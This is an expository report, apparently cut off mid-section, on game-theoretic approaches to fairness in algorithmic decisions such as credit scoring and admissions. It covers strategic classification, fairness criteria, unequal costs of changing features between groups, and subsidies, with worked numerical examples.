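# Game-theoretic approaches to fairness in algorithmic decision-making and their limits

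## What a game-theoretic model of fairness contains

A game-theoretic model of fairness describes the parties and their aims, predicts how they will act under a given rule, and judges the outcome by some criterion of fairness. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. It applies to algorithmic decision-making because people often know something about how an algorithm will judge them and act on that knowledge. In loan scoring, school matching and automated advertising auctions, a rule that looks fair on last year's data can give a different result once people adjust to it.

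### A lender and its borrowers

Suppose a lender announces that it will lend to anyone with a credit score of 700 or more. Past borrowers who reached 700 without trying to usually repaid, and the lender wants to lend to people like them and to nobody else. A loan is worth $305 to each borrower. Each extra point on the score costs $10 in fees and effort, and buying points does nothing for the borrower's ability to repay. (The numbers are invented.)

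The players are the lender and the borrowers. The lender's action is its choice of cut-off, and a borrower's action is the number of points to buy. A payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome suits a player. A borrower's payoff is $305 if the loan is approved, less the money spent on points, and the lender's is the share of borrowers it classifies correctly. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the cut-off is 700, the best response of a borrower who starts at 680 is to spend $200 on points and take the loan. A borrower who starts at 650 would have to spend $500 to gain $305, and so buys no points. Everyone up to 30 points below the cut-off buys the missing points, so the lender approves everyone who started at 670 or above.

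This is not an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. The borrowers who bought points all sit at exactly 700, so the lender could exclude them by raising the cut-off to 701, though it would also lose the few who started at 700. A cut-off of 730 does produce an equilibrium. Borrowers who started between 700 and 729 buy enough points to reach 730, those who started below 700 find it too expensive, and the lender lends to exactly the people it wanted, so neither side can do better by changing its own action alone. But a borrower who started at 710 has spent $200 to get a loan that the lender was always willing to make. This expense seems even worse if one group pays more per point than another, as the section on screening discusses.

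When one side commits to a rule first and the other side responds to it, the game is a Stackelberg game. The lender reasons backwards: for each cut-off it works out how borrowers would respond, and it then picks the cut-off whose final result it likes best. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, wrote this down in general form. An applicant has features x and a true qualification h(x), which is +1 or −1. The decision-maker publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1), and the applicant can change x to y at a manipulation cost c(x, y). The applicant's best response is

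Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y),

and the decision-maker chooses f to maximise the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so an applicant changes features only if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than 2. The target is h(x), the qualification the applicant started with. Hardt and colleagues have in mind cases like the number of books in a household, which predicts success at school until parents learn that it counts and fill the attic with unread ones. The form has lasted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) and *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) both start from the same Stackelberg game, with an added weight for how heavily cost counts against acceptance.

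Assuming that changes to features never affect a person's true qualification is a modelling choice, and a poor one for some features. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes features that affect true qualification from those that are only correlated with it. Paying off old debt raises a credit score and makes the borrower more creditworthy, while opening another card may raise only the score.

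American credit scoring provides a real example of the game. FICO (2023), which produces the most widely used scores, tells consumers that the approximate weights are 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. The exact formula is private, but borrowers found an easy way to raise their scores without it. Under US rules dating from 1975, lenders must consider a spouse's account on which the applicant is an "authorized user", someone who may use the card without owing the debt. The Federal Reserve had heard from women who could not get credit because banks reported joint accounts only in the husband's name. Credit records generally do not show which authorized users are spouses, so scoring models counted them all. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how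 companies began in 2007 to sell strangers a place on accounts with good histories. Buyers got the benefit of the history but not the card or the account number. FICO then revised its model to give such accounts less weight, but it could not completely prevent people from using a fairness rule to raise their scores this way without dropping information that the law required lenders to consider.

Money (2026) reported on a study in which researchers from Rice and Wisconsin–Madison followed credit records over 16 years. Young adults who had borrowed a credit history by being added to a relative's card had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. They were later 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on payments than people who had started with the same score unaided. This gap is in the direction the model predicts, although it is modest and many of these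 borrowers were probably not gaming the score, since a parent had simply added them to a card.

### Choosing the rule instead of predicting the response

Mechanism design starts from a desired result and looks for a rule, called a mechanism, that will produce it when people pursue their own interests. This reverses the earlier task of predicting what people would do under a given rule. Moving the cut-off from 700 to 730 was a small example of mechanism design. The usual difficulty is that the designer lacks information that only the participants have, such as how much a family prefers one school to another or what an advertising slot is worth to a bidder. Asking them does not help if they gain more by lying.

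Some rules remove the reason to lie. Suppose the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at $10 and whose strongest rival bids $8 can bid $10 and win the item for $8. Bidding $9 or $20 gives the same result, and bidding $7 loses the item and the $2 gain. If the rival bids $12, the bidder can win only by paying more than the item is worth to them. Misreporting never helps, so the auction is strategy-proof, as are some matching rules for school places. Strategy-proofness does not make the result fair, since the auction gives the item to whoever will pay most. A designer who wants some other result has to build it into the rule and then check that participants still have no reason to lie.

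The best rule can also be too hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for simple cost structures, in which each state has a fixed cost regardless of how the applicant reached it. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

Research on adversarial training for fairness also uses the vocabulary of game theory, but its players are two algorithms in a single training run. One is trained to make predictions, and the other, the auditor, is trained to detect group membership from those predictions. One gains what the other loses. In the models this report covers, the applicants are people and institutions with their own aims, which can coincide with the decision-maker's, as when a good student gets into a good college.

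### Criteria of fairness

A hypothetical lender with perfect foresight has 100 loan applicants from group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom would. It lends to exactly the 90 who would repay.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require the lender to accept the same share of each group. The far-sighted lender does not meet this requirement, since it accepts 60% of A and 30% of B. To meet it while making the same number of loans, the lender would have to make 45 in each group, turning away 15 people in A who would repay and lending to 15 in B who would not.

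Equal true positive rates require the same share of acceptances among the qualified members of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gives the condition as

Pr(accepted | group A, would repay) = Pr(accepted | group B, would repay).

The far-sighted lender meets this criterion because it accepts 100% of the people who would repay in both groups, while the lender that equalised selection rates fails it by accepting 75% of them in A and 100% in B. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal acceptance rates among people who would not repay. Both are group fairness criteria, as is parity of selection, and the example shows that a rule can satisfy one such criterion by breaking another. Criteria that refer to true qualification are also hard to apply in practice, because a lender finds out whether somebody repays only after making the loan.

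A group average can hide arbitrary treatment of the people in the group. A lender could meet parity by choosing borrowers carefully from group A and at random from group B. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes cases where parity holds but individuals still fare badly, and uses them to argue for individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Formally, the difference between two people's chances of a given outcome must be no larger than the distance between them, on a scale that measures similarity for the task at hand. Somebody has to supply that scale, and people may well disagree about it.

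Any sharp cut-off has trouble here, because scores of 729 and 730 are nearly the same but lead to opposite decisions. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed thresholds violate individual fairness when applicants can respond, and they compute randomised rules that satisfy it. Randomising might help because it reduces what a borrower gains from each extra point. If the lender raises the chance of a loan by one percentage point for each point of score between 650 and 750, an extra point is worth about $3 to a borrower but still costs $10, so nobody buys any. The decisions become less accurate, however, since a borrower at 700 gets the loan only half the time. Podimata adds that randomised decisions can also create legal problems.

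Envy-freeness, a criterion from the theory of dividing goods, requires that each person value their own share at least as much as anyone else's. For example, a borrower with a small, cheap loan and another with a large, expensive one may both prefer to keep their own. The criterion relies only on each person's own preferences, so no outsider has to judge who is similar to whom. But it counts everyone's envy equally, however strong their claim to the good. Researchers on school matching therefore use a narrower version, justified envy, which counts a student's envy of another only if the first student has higher priority at the other's school.

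Total welfare adds up how well off everyone is. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write it as the average of w(x) · u(x, y; π), where u is what a person with features x and true outcome y gets from policy π, and w(x) is the weight a planner gives that person. Equal weights give the utilitarian sum, and larger weights for poor applicants favour them. Welfare includes the $200 that the borrower at 710 spent on points, which selection rates and true positive rates would leave out.

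### A constraint in one field, an objective in the other

Machine learning and mechanism design use these criteria differently. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) compare the two fields in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*. In machine learning, the designer typically maximises accuracy subject to a fairness constraint that keeps the gap between groups below some limit. In mechanism design, the objective itself is typically a measure of benefit to people, such as weighted welfare, and the designer maximises it subject to the participants' incentives.

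An algorithm under a fairness constraint selects the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint, which need not be the fairest rule. The constraint also does not account for what a decision is worth to the person who receives it. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures on American mortgages showing that lenders refused 27.4% of Black applicants and about 11% of white applicants. Among those who got a loan, 39% of Black borrowers paid more than 5% interest, compared with 28% of white borrowers. A classifier that records only "accepted" treats a cheap loan and an expensive one as the same outcome. The expensive loan is also harder to repay, so the lender's terms affect who later counts as creditworthy.

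Rosenfeld and Xu argue that maximising accuracy already means maximising a welfare function, though an odd one in which everybody gains the same amount from a correct prediction and everybody counts equally. Rightly refusing a borrower adds as much to total welfare as rightly accepting one. They also object that fairness constraints let policymakers decide only what to equalise, with no way to consider how much benefit the system produces overall.

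Finocchiaro and colleagues fault mechanism design for taking preferences and the distribution of information as known, and for missing systematic patterns of discrimination between groups. Welfare economists also rarely explain where the weights w(x) should come from, which can hide the hardest question of fairness. The contrast between the fields is only a tendency, since much of the work on school choice imposes requirements such as the absence of justified envy without maximising any sum. Some recent work combines the two approaches. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) uses payments because only the users know how much a correct prediction is worth to them, and finds that total payments stay below a fixed bound for one class of linear methods.

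### What the models assume about participants

The claim that a cut-off of 730 sorts borrowers perfectly depends on assumptions about the people involved. Most work on strategic classification makes the same assumptions, and versions of them appear in models of matching and auctions. They deserve scrutiny because, according to Podimata, the field has yet to find a concrete domain in which to apply its results.

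- Participants know the rule. Podimata calls this far from the truth in most settings, and FICO's outline of its weights is a case in point. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines applicants who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, and warns that a decision-maker can go wrong by treating the estimate as if it were the rule itself.

- Participants know what they want. In the basic model everyone wants acceptance, usually by the same amount. In a school match each family must be able to rank the schools.

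- Participants compute a best response. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the plain payoff with a curved one, under which further gains can count for less, and proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium still exists under certain conditions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who learn over repeated rounds and who err more often when their two best options are close. Equilibrium can survive such changes, but the best rule need not stay the same.

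- The designer knows what it costs participants to respond. Here the evidence pulls in two directions. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were well off. Podimata describes a later theoretical result by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024): a designer who trusts a single cost estimate has no useful guarantee unless the estimate is exactly right. The theorem concerns the worst case and the experiment one dataset, so both can hold. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adds a further complication, in which today's rule affects what it will cost people to respond tomorrow.

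- Everyone takes part. Rosenfeld and Xu note that a university can equalise its predictions across groups and still fail in practice if members of a minority group decide that applying is not worth it.

- The designer keeps to the rule. A lender might promise to ignore a feature that is easy to buy, so that nobody wastes money on it. Once borrowers leave the feature alone it becomes informative again, and the lender is tempted to use it. Borrowers who foresee this will not believe the promise. FICO's change to the weight of authorized-user accounts shows that real scoring rules do move after people have responded to them.

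## Screening applicants who face unequal costs of changing their features

Raising the cut-off from 700 to 730 worked for the lender in the previous section because every borrower paid the same $10 per point. If some borrowers pay $10 and others $20, no single cut-off can offset the points that both groups buy. The remaining mistakes favour the borrowers who pay $10, even when the lender knows what everyone pays.

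### Raising the bar when everyone pays the same price

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, as in the lender's, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and applicants then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. If there is only one feature, the decision-maker can do what the lender did at 730 and publish the highest value that an applicant who starts exactly at the true cut-off would find worth reaching. The rule then accepts the same people that the true cut-off would have accepted if nobody had responded.

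Most applicants have many features, and Hardt and colleagues handle these by assuming that costs are "separable". In the simplest case this means

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)},

where g(x) is the price of having features x, however the applicant came by them. Applicants can swap one set of features for another of the same price at no cost, so no rule can keep such people apart. The decision-maker may as well rank everyone by g and look for the best cut-off on that one scale. To find it, the method takes a sample of people whose true qualification is known, counts the mistakes that each possible cut-off would produce once applicants had responded, and keeps the best. Even the best rule against strategic applicants may be less accurate than one used on people who never respond, because price and qualification can rank people differently.

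*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they require that, between any two sets of features, a move in at least one direction be free. For example, if one student has high test scores and few activities and another has low scores and many activities, at least one of them could acquire the other's features at no cost.

The remedy survives without this oddity. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, charge for each feature separately and give no refund for lowering one. Raising feature i by one unit costs αᵢ, and the rule adds up the features with weights wᵢ and accepts totals of at least b. An applicant who responds puts all the effort into the feature with the highest ratio wᵢ/αᵢ, since it yields the most points for the money. If acceptance is worth β, an applicant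 can gain at most

β · max(wᵢ/αᵢ)

points. Raising b by this amount reproduces exactly the decisions that the old rule would have made on unaltered features.

Both results require all applicants to face the same costs. This may have been a fair approximation in Hardt and colleagues' experiment on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam. The costs there represented the revenue a spammer loses by, for example, deleting a link, and spammers are in much the same business as one another. A single price is harder to defend for families paying for test preparation, because their circumstances differ.

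### Two groups and one cut-off

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, divide the applicants into an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. Each applicant starts with a feature x between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and can raise it to y. The payoff for a member of group m is

f(y) − (c_m(y) − c_m(x)),

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so nobody spends more than 1 to get in. The groups differ by a cost condition: for every x and every higher y,

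c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x).

The same increase therefore costs a member of B at least as much as a member of A. The cost can be money, time or getting access to information, and the same fee is a greater burden for a poorer household.

The decision-maker knows both cost functions and the true cut-off for each group. It wants to minimise the penalty

C_FP × (share of applicants wrongly admitted) + C_FN × (share wrongly rejected),

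where C_FP and C_FN are the costs of the two kinds of error. It must also publish one rule for everybody. Hu and colleagues impose this ban because few decision-makers can openly apply different standards to different groups, especially where the law protects the attribute in question.

Suppose that the true cut-off is 0.6 in both groups, and that each unit of change costs 5 in group A and 10 in group B. Members of A will then rise by up to 1/5 = 0.2 and members of B by up to 1/10 = 0.1, assuming that applicants who would only break even make the change. A decision-maker that faced only A would make no mistakes if it published a cut-off of 0.8. For B alone, that cut-off would be 0.7. Hu and colleagues give the general formula σ_m = c_m⁻¹(c_m(τ_m) + 1), where τ_m is the true cut-off for group m.

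When both groups are present, the best cut-off lies between 0.7 and 0.8, whatever the two penalties are. A cut-off of 0.65, for instance, admits members of A who started at 0.45 and members of B who started at 0.55. Raising it to 0.7 excludes unqualified people from both groups without excluding anyone qualified. Lowering a cut-off from above 0.8 to 0.8 admits more qualified people from both groups and no additional unqualified people.

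Any published cut-off within that range admits some unqualified members of A and rejects some qualified members of B. For example, a cut-off of 0.75 admits members of A who started at 0.55 or above, but only those members of B who started at 0.65 or above. It therefore admits unqualified members of A who started between 0.55 and 0.6 and rejects qualified members of B who started between 0.6 and 0.65. An applicant from A who started at 0.55 and one from B who started at 0.65 both present 0.75, so a rule that ignores group membership has to treat them alike.

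The table gives the mistakes for 1,000 applicants in each group, with starting scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Published cut-off | A admitted from | B admitted from | Unqualified admitted, A | Unqualified admitted, B | Qualified rejected, A | Qualified rejected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
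| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

Within the sensible range of cut-offs, the only possible errors are admitting unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B. Only one of these errors occurs at each end of the range, and both occur everywhere in between. Hu and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of features when costs are linear.

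The total is 100 mistakes at every cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8, so a decision-maker that weighs both kinds of error equally has no reason to prefer one cut-off to another. But a lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, which is enough to make it choose 0.8. A decision-maker would also choose 0.8 if A outnumbered B, because mistakes about the larger group would then carry more weight. In both cases, all the remaining errors are rejections of qualified people in B. The best cut-off can also depend on the shape of the cost functions. Hu and colleagues show that when the groups are equal in size, scores are evenly spread, penalties are equal and A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's, the best cut-off is the lower end of the range if each further unit of change costs less than the last, and the upper end if it costs more.

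The direction of the errors also depends on the assumption that B's true cut-off is no higher than A's. Hu and colleagues defend this assumption with research showing that American SAT scores are skewed by race even before accounting for test preparation, so the same score can indicate a better-prepared student in the disadvantaged group. If B's true cut-off were 0.55, the sensible range would widen to 0.65–0.8 and the minimum number of mistakes would rise to 150. If it were 0.7, a published cut-off of 0.8 would sort both groups perfectly. Above 0.7, the errors would start to favour B. The result therefore applies only when a difference in true cut-offs does not offset B's higher costs.

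Better data would not remove these errors, because the decision-maker in the model already knows everything except who belongs to which group, or knows that too but may not use it. Separate cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two groups would eliminate the errors, if the law allowed them. The decision-maker could also pay part of B's costs, which the next section examines.

### What qualified applicants pay

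Counting mistakes leaves out the applicants who get the right result but have to pay for it. At a cut-off of 0.75, a qualified applicant who starts at 0.7 pays 0.25 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this expense by the social burden, which is the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could be accepted:

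burden(f) = E[ min c(x, y) over all y that f accepts | x is qualified ].

In the example, the burden on each group grows quickly as the cut-off rises.

| Published cut-off | Mistakes among 2,000 applicants | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.7 removes two-thirds of the mistakes and places a modest burden on qualified applicants. A further increase to 0.8 removes no more mistakes but quadruples the burden on both groups. A decision-maker that considers only accuracy would regard 0.7 and 0.8 as equally good, even though applicants would clearly prefer 0.7.

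Milli and colleagues prove a general trade-off between accuracy and the burden on qualified people in a population with one cost function. They rank people by their probability of being qualified, so the most accurate rule for applicants who never change their features accepts everyone above 50%. As the cut-off rises from there, accuracy against strategic applicants increases to a peak and then declines, while the burden never decreases. Any rule that is more accurate than the 50% cut-off therefore burdens qualified people more, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any cut-off from 50% up to that peak.

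They argue that the right choice usually lies between the two extremes. One of their examples is aid organisations after a natural disaster. A high cut-off may exclude people in real need who find it very hard to change how they appear in the data, but a low one lets false claims use up scarce supplies. They also suggest starting with a low cut-off and raising it gradually, since applicants take time to learn how a new rule works.

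A decision-maker may settle on a lower cut-off even if it has no concern for applicants. Suppose the lender of the previous section has set its cut-off at 720, and that borrowers are spread evenly over the scores. Those who started between 690 and 719 have paid to reach 720, and the lender wants the two-thirds of them who started at 700 or above. Raising the cut-off to 721 after they have moved would exclude all of them, so the lender keeps it at 720. This makes 720 an equilibrium too, and a borrower who started at 710 pays $100 to reach it instead of $200 to reach 730. The lender does better at 730, but only if it can commit to that cut-off before borrowers respond. Milli and colleagues prove that such equilibria form a continuous range that ends at the most accurate cut-off, and that the lower ones impose less burden.

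The gap between the groups has a simple form when only their costs differ. If every change costs B κ times what it costs A, and qualified people in both groups start with the same spread of features, then

burden on B − burden on A = (κ − 1) × burden on A.

In the example κ is 2, so the gap equals A's burden and widens whenever the cut-off rises. Milli and colleagues worry about such a gap because some qualified people may decide that applying is not worth it, and those who get in may carry the expense afterwards, for example as student debt.

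The measure of Milli and colleagues includes costs that nobody incurs. A member of B who starts at 0.6 and faces a cut-off of 0.75 adds 1.5 to the total, although acceptance is worth only 1 and the person will give up. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts the effort that qualified people make. This reverses the comparison in the example. At the same cut-off, effort averages 0.14 among qualified members of A and 0.13 among those of B, because the people in B who gave up made no effort. Since counting only effort makes a group's burden look smaller when its members are excluded, the measure of Milli and colleagues seems better for comparing groups.

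Unequal burdens can also arise when everyone faces the same costs, if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. In a set of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who went on to repay tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of about 58 for the best loan rates. The researchers then assumed a fixed cost per point and calculated the burden on each group. The gap in burden between Black and white borrowers grew as the cut-off rose, and it grew faster when they assumed a higher cost per point for Black borrowers. The scores and repayments are real but the costs are assumed, so the exercise supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A later section covers experiments that measure what it costs people to change their features.

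### When the effort is real

Everything so far treats a change of features as gaming that leaves the applicant no better qualified. Hu and colleagues assume, for instance, that test preparation raises scores without making anyone readier for college. Some of Milli and colleagues' examples of unequal costs fit this assumption badly. They cite research on universities that stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth, for fathers as well as mothers. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, and the suggested reason is that men got more research done during the year. The costs were clearly unequal, but the additional research was presumably a real achievement rather than gaming.

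Suppose now that every rise in score in the two-group example is a real rise in ability. The decision-maker can publish the true cut-off of 0.6. Members of A who started at 0.4 or above and members of B who started at 0.5 or above raise their scores to 0.6, become qualified, and are admitted. Nobody is wrongly admitted or rejected, and people who were qualified from the start do not need to raise their scores. The decision-maker no longer has a reason to raise the cut-off or a trade-off to make between accuracy and burden. Milli and colleagues concede part of this when they say that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule leads others to improve.

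Group B's higher costs put it at a disadvantage even without the gaming assumption. At any cut-off above 0.6, qualified members of B who fall below it still face twice the cost of reaching it that their counterparts in A do, and some may give up. Even at 0.6, the number of qualified people rises from 400 to 600 in A but only from 400 to 500 in B. An audit that counted errors would find none, because the 100 people in B for whom improving was too costly really are unqualified. Hu and colleagues suspect that this case may be worse than gaming, because the resulting inequality appears to be justified.

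Shrivastava and colleagues study a case between pure gaming and certain improvement, in which applicants who change their features have the same chance of being qualified as people who had those features all along. With one feature, and a chance of being qualified that rises steadily with it, the most accurate cut-off is no lower than the one set for applicants who never respond and no higher than the one set as if every change were gaming. Raising the cut-off above the lower of these can improve accuracy because applicants who move just far enough to reach the lower one have only an even chance of being qualified, and a higher cut-off makes them move further, which raises that chance. The researchers also show that, of the two extremes, the higher cut-off is the better approximation of the most accurate one.

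Their assumption suits features such as coursework or professional training, but it would be wrong for owning books that go unread. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain why one cannot tell from past data which case applies. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may simply be more likely to contribute. The company's records could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions improves applicants only if the first explanation is true. Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement would also have to discover which features cause which, which is notoriously hard.

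Dropping every feature that has no causal effect is not enough. A test score does not cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to raise it, a rule based on the score will still lead applicants to learn. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) examines the reverse problem and finds that no rule can induce the desired kind of effort if applicants could raise their features more by putting that effort into something else. The section on hiring standards covers models that focus mainly on investment in skill.

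Real effort also changes which fairness guarantees a decision-maker can give the two groups. In a gaming model, the share of qualified people in each group is fixed, at 40% in the example. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the decision rule influence that share. By a well-known theorem, when the shares differ, a rule cannot, except in special cases, give both groups equal error rates and also make acceptance equally good evidence of qualification in both. Penn and Patty avoid this conflict by varying the stakes, meaning the reward or penalty attached to a decision, until both groups behave alike. In the example, acceptance would have to be worth 2 to members of B instead of 1. Rising by 0.2 would then be worth the effort for them, as it is for members of A, and 60% of each group would end up qualified. However, the same decision would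 have different consequences for different groups, which many people would also call unfair.

Even a change that leaves qualification the same is not necessarily deceptive. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) describes Black activists who reword their social media posts, or post text as screenshots, because moderation software wrongly flags terms associated with race. The posts are acceptable both before and after the change. Similarly, when the qualified member of B moves from 0.65 to 0.75, at a cost equal to the value of acceptance, the change counts as manipulation in the model, but it prevents the rule from wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant.

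## Subsidies and fairness constraints when applicants respond

In the two-group example, a decision-maker that must publish one cut-off makes at least 100 mistakes, all in favour of group A. Researchers have proposed paying part of group B's costs, adding fairness constraints, randomising the cut-off, and giving every applicant the help that only some can buy. Each proposal changes someone's behaviour, and sometimes that change cancels the benefit.

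### Paying part of group B's costs

Hu and colleagues let the decision-maker pay a fixed proportion of what each member of B spends on changing features. The decision-maker chooses this proportion together with the cut-off. Its penalty now includes the money spent, multiplied by a weight λ, as well as the two kinds of error.

In the example, where a unit of change costs 5 in group A and 10 in group B, every published cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 gives the minimum of 100 mistakes, and only the mix of false positives and false negatives changes. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker therefore chooses 0.7 if rejecting a qualified applicant costs it more than accepting an unqualified one (C_FN > C_FP). If it pays half of B's costs, members of B can rise by 0.2, as members of A can, and a cut-off of 0.8 sorts both groups perfectly. The burdens in the table are what qualified people pay after any subsidy.

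| Policy | A admitted from | B admitted from | Mistakes among 2,000 | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0.7, no subsidy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Cut-off 0.7, half of B's costs paid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cut-off 0.8, no subsidy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cut-off 0.8, half of B's costs paid | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row removes every mistake, but no applicant gains. The same members of B get in, though one who started at 0.65 now pays 0.75 instead of 0.50, and one who started at 0.75 pays 0.25 instead of nothing. In A, people who started between 0.5 and 0.6 lose their places, and those who started between 0.6 and 0.8 pay more. This happens because the decision-maker raises the cut-off until a barely qualified member of B has to spend the full value of acceptance, however cheap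 each point is. When points are cheaper, spending falls more slowly as the starting score rises.

The subsidy costs the decision-maker 100 times the value of one acceptance. If the decision-maker can choose any share to subsidize, it will pay as much as half when avoiding a wrongful acceptance is worth at least 1.5 times what acceptance is worth to an applicant. Below that ratio, it pays a smaller share or nothing. A smaller subsidy raises the cut-off by less but still leaves no applicant better off.

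The same subsidy helps B if the lender loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan. Such a lender starts at 0.8, and the subsidy gets it to accept 100 qualified members of B whom it used to reject, halves B's burden and leaves A unaffected. So the subsidy hurts B when the decision-maker was already treating B accurately, and helps B when it was not.

Hu and colleagues show that the harm does not depend on linear costs. In their main example, both kinds of error count equally, λ is 3/4, and the true cut-offs are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker publishes a cut-off of 0.398 and makes no mistakes about B. With a subsidy, it pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546, which shuts out qualified members of B who started between 0.3 and 0.348. They also consider a flat subsidy, which covers each person's costs up to a fixed amount. Some individuals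 can gain from it, but both groups can still lose on average.

They advise a well-meaning decision-maker to keep its decisions the same when it introduces a subsidy. Holding the cut-off at 0.7 would help B, as the second row of the table shows, but the decision-maker would pay for the subsidy and make twice as many mistakes. It would need a reason other than accuracy to keep a promise not to move the cut-off.

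If a subsidy instead pays for real improvement, so that a higher score means greater ability, the decision-maker can leave the cut-off at 0.6. Halving B's costs then raises the number of qualified people in B from 500 to 600, the same as in A. Paying for tutoring that teaches the subject may therefore work where paying for test-taking tricks does not.

### Equal selection rates and unequal costs

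A regulator might instead require the decision-maker to accept the same share of each group. Keswani and Celis show that this can leave the disadvantaged group with much higher costs, because a selection rate depends on how many people fall short of the cut-off, not on how far short they fall.

Suppose that separate cut-offs accept 40% of each group, and that rejected applicants fall short by 10 points on average in A and 20 in B. If B pays k times as much per point as A, the gap in average cost per member is

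gap = share rejected × (k × B's average shortfall − A's average shortfall).

The gap is 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6 with equal prices and 0.6 × (40 − 10) = 18 if B pays double. The selection rates are equal in both cases. Like the social burden of Milli and colleagues, this measure includes costs that nobody would pay.

Keswani and Celis therefore add a constraint on the costs themselves. The decision-maker minimises its prediction error subject to

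burden on B − burden on A ≤ g,

where g is usually 0. The burdens can cover everyone or only people who are truly qualified. Since a lender rarely knows exactly what applicants pay, the method replaces the left-hand side with an upper limit, which it calculates from the share rejected in each group, their average score, and the steepest and shallowest rates at which costs might rise.

They tried this on credit scores for about 116,000 white and 16,000 Black Americans, rescaled to run from 1 to 100, with an assumed cost of 1 per point. They examined every pair of cut-offs for the two groups. Among pairs with nearly equal selection rates, the gap in burden ranged from 12 points in favour of Black borrowers to 30 points against them. The most accurate pair was right 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the most accurate pair that met the new constraint.

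The second test used census-type records on about 251,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Keswani and Celis assumed that any change in occupation, type of employer or working hours was twice as burdensome for Black people as for white people. An ordinary classifier produced a burden gap of 2.23. Requiring Black people's selection rate to be at least as high as white people's cut the gap to 1.12, and constraining the burden cut it to 0.04. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%, but the selection rate for Black people was 24 percentage points above the rate for white people. Equalising the burden therefore made selection rates unequal, and some white applicants lost places.

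These accuracy figures were measured on data recorded before anyone had responded to the new rule, and the costs are assumed. For the credit data, the repair also relies on separate cut-offs, which the law may forbid. Keswani and Celis concede that making changes easier could encourage gaming, but they argue that even if a feature is flawed, one group should not be able to exploit it more easily than another.

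### Telling applicants about the fairness rule

A constraint that holds on past data can also fail once people respond. Take 100 applicants in each group, with the same costs as before, so that members of A can rise by 0.2 and members of B by 0.1:

| Starting score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 10 |
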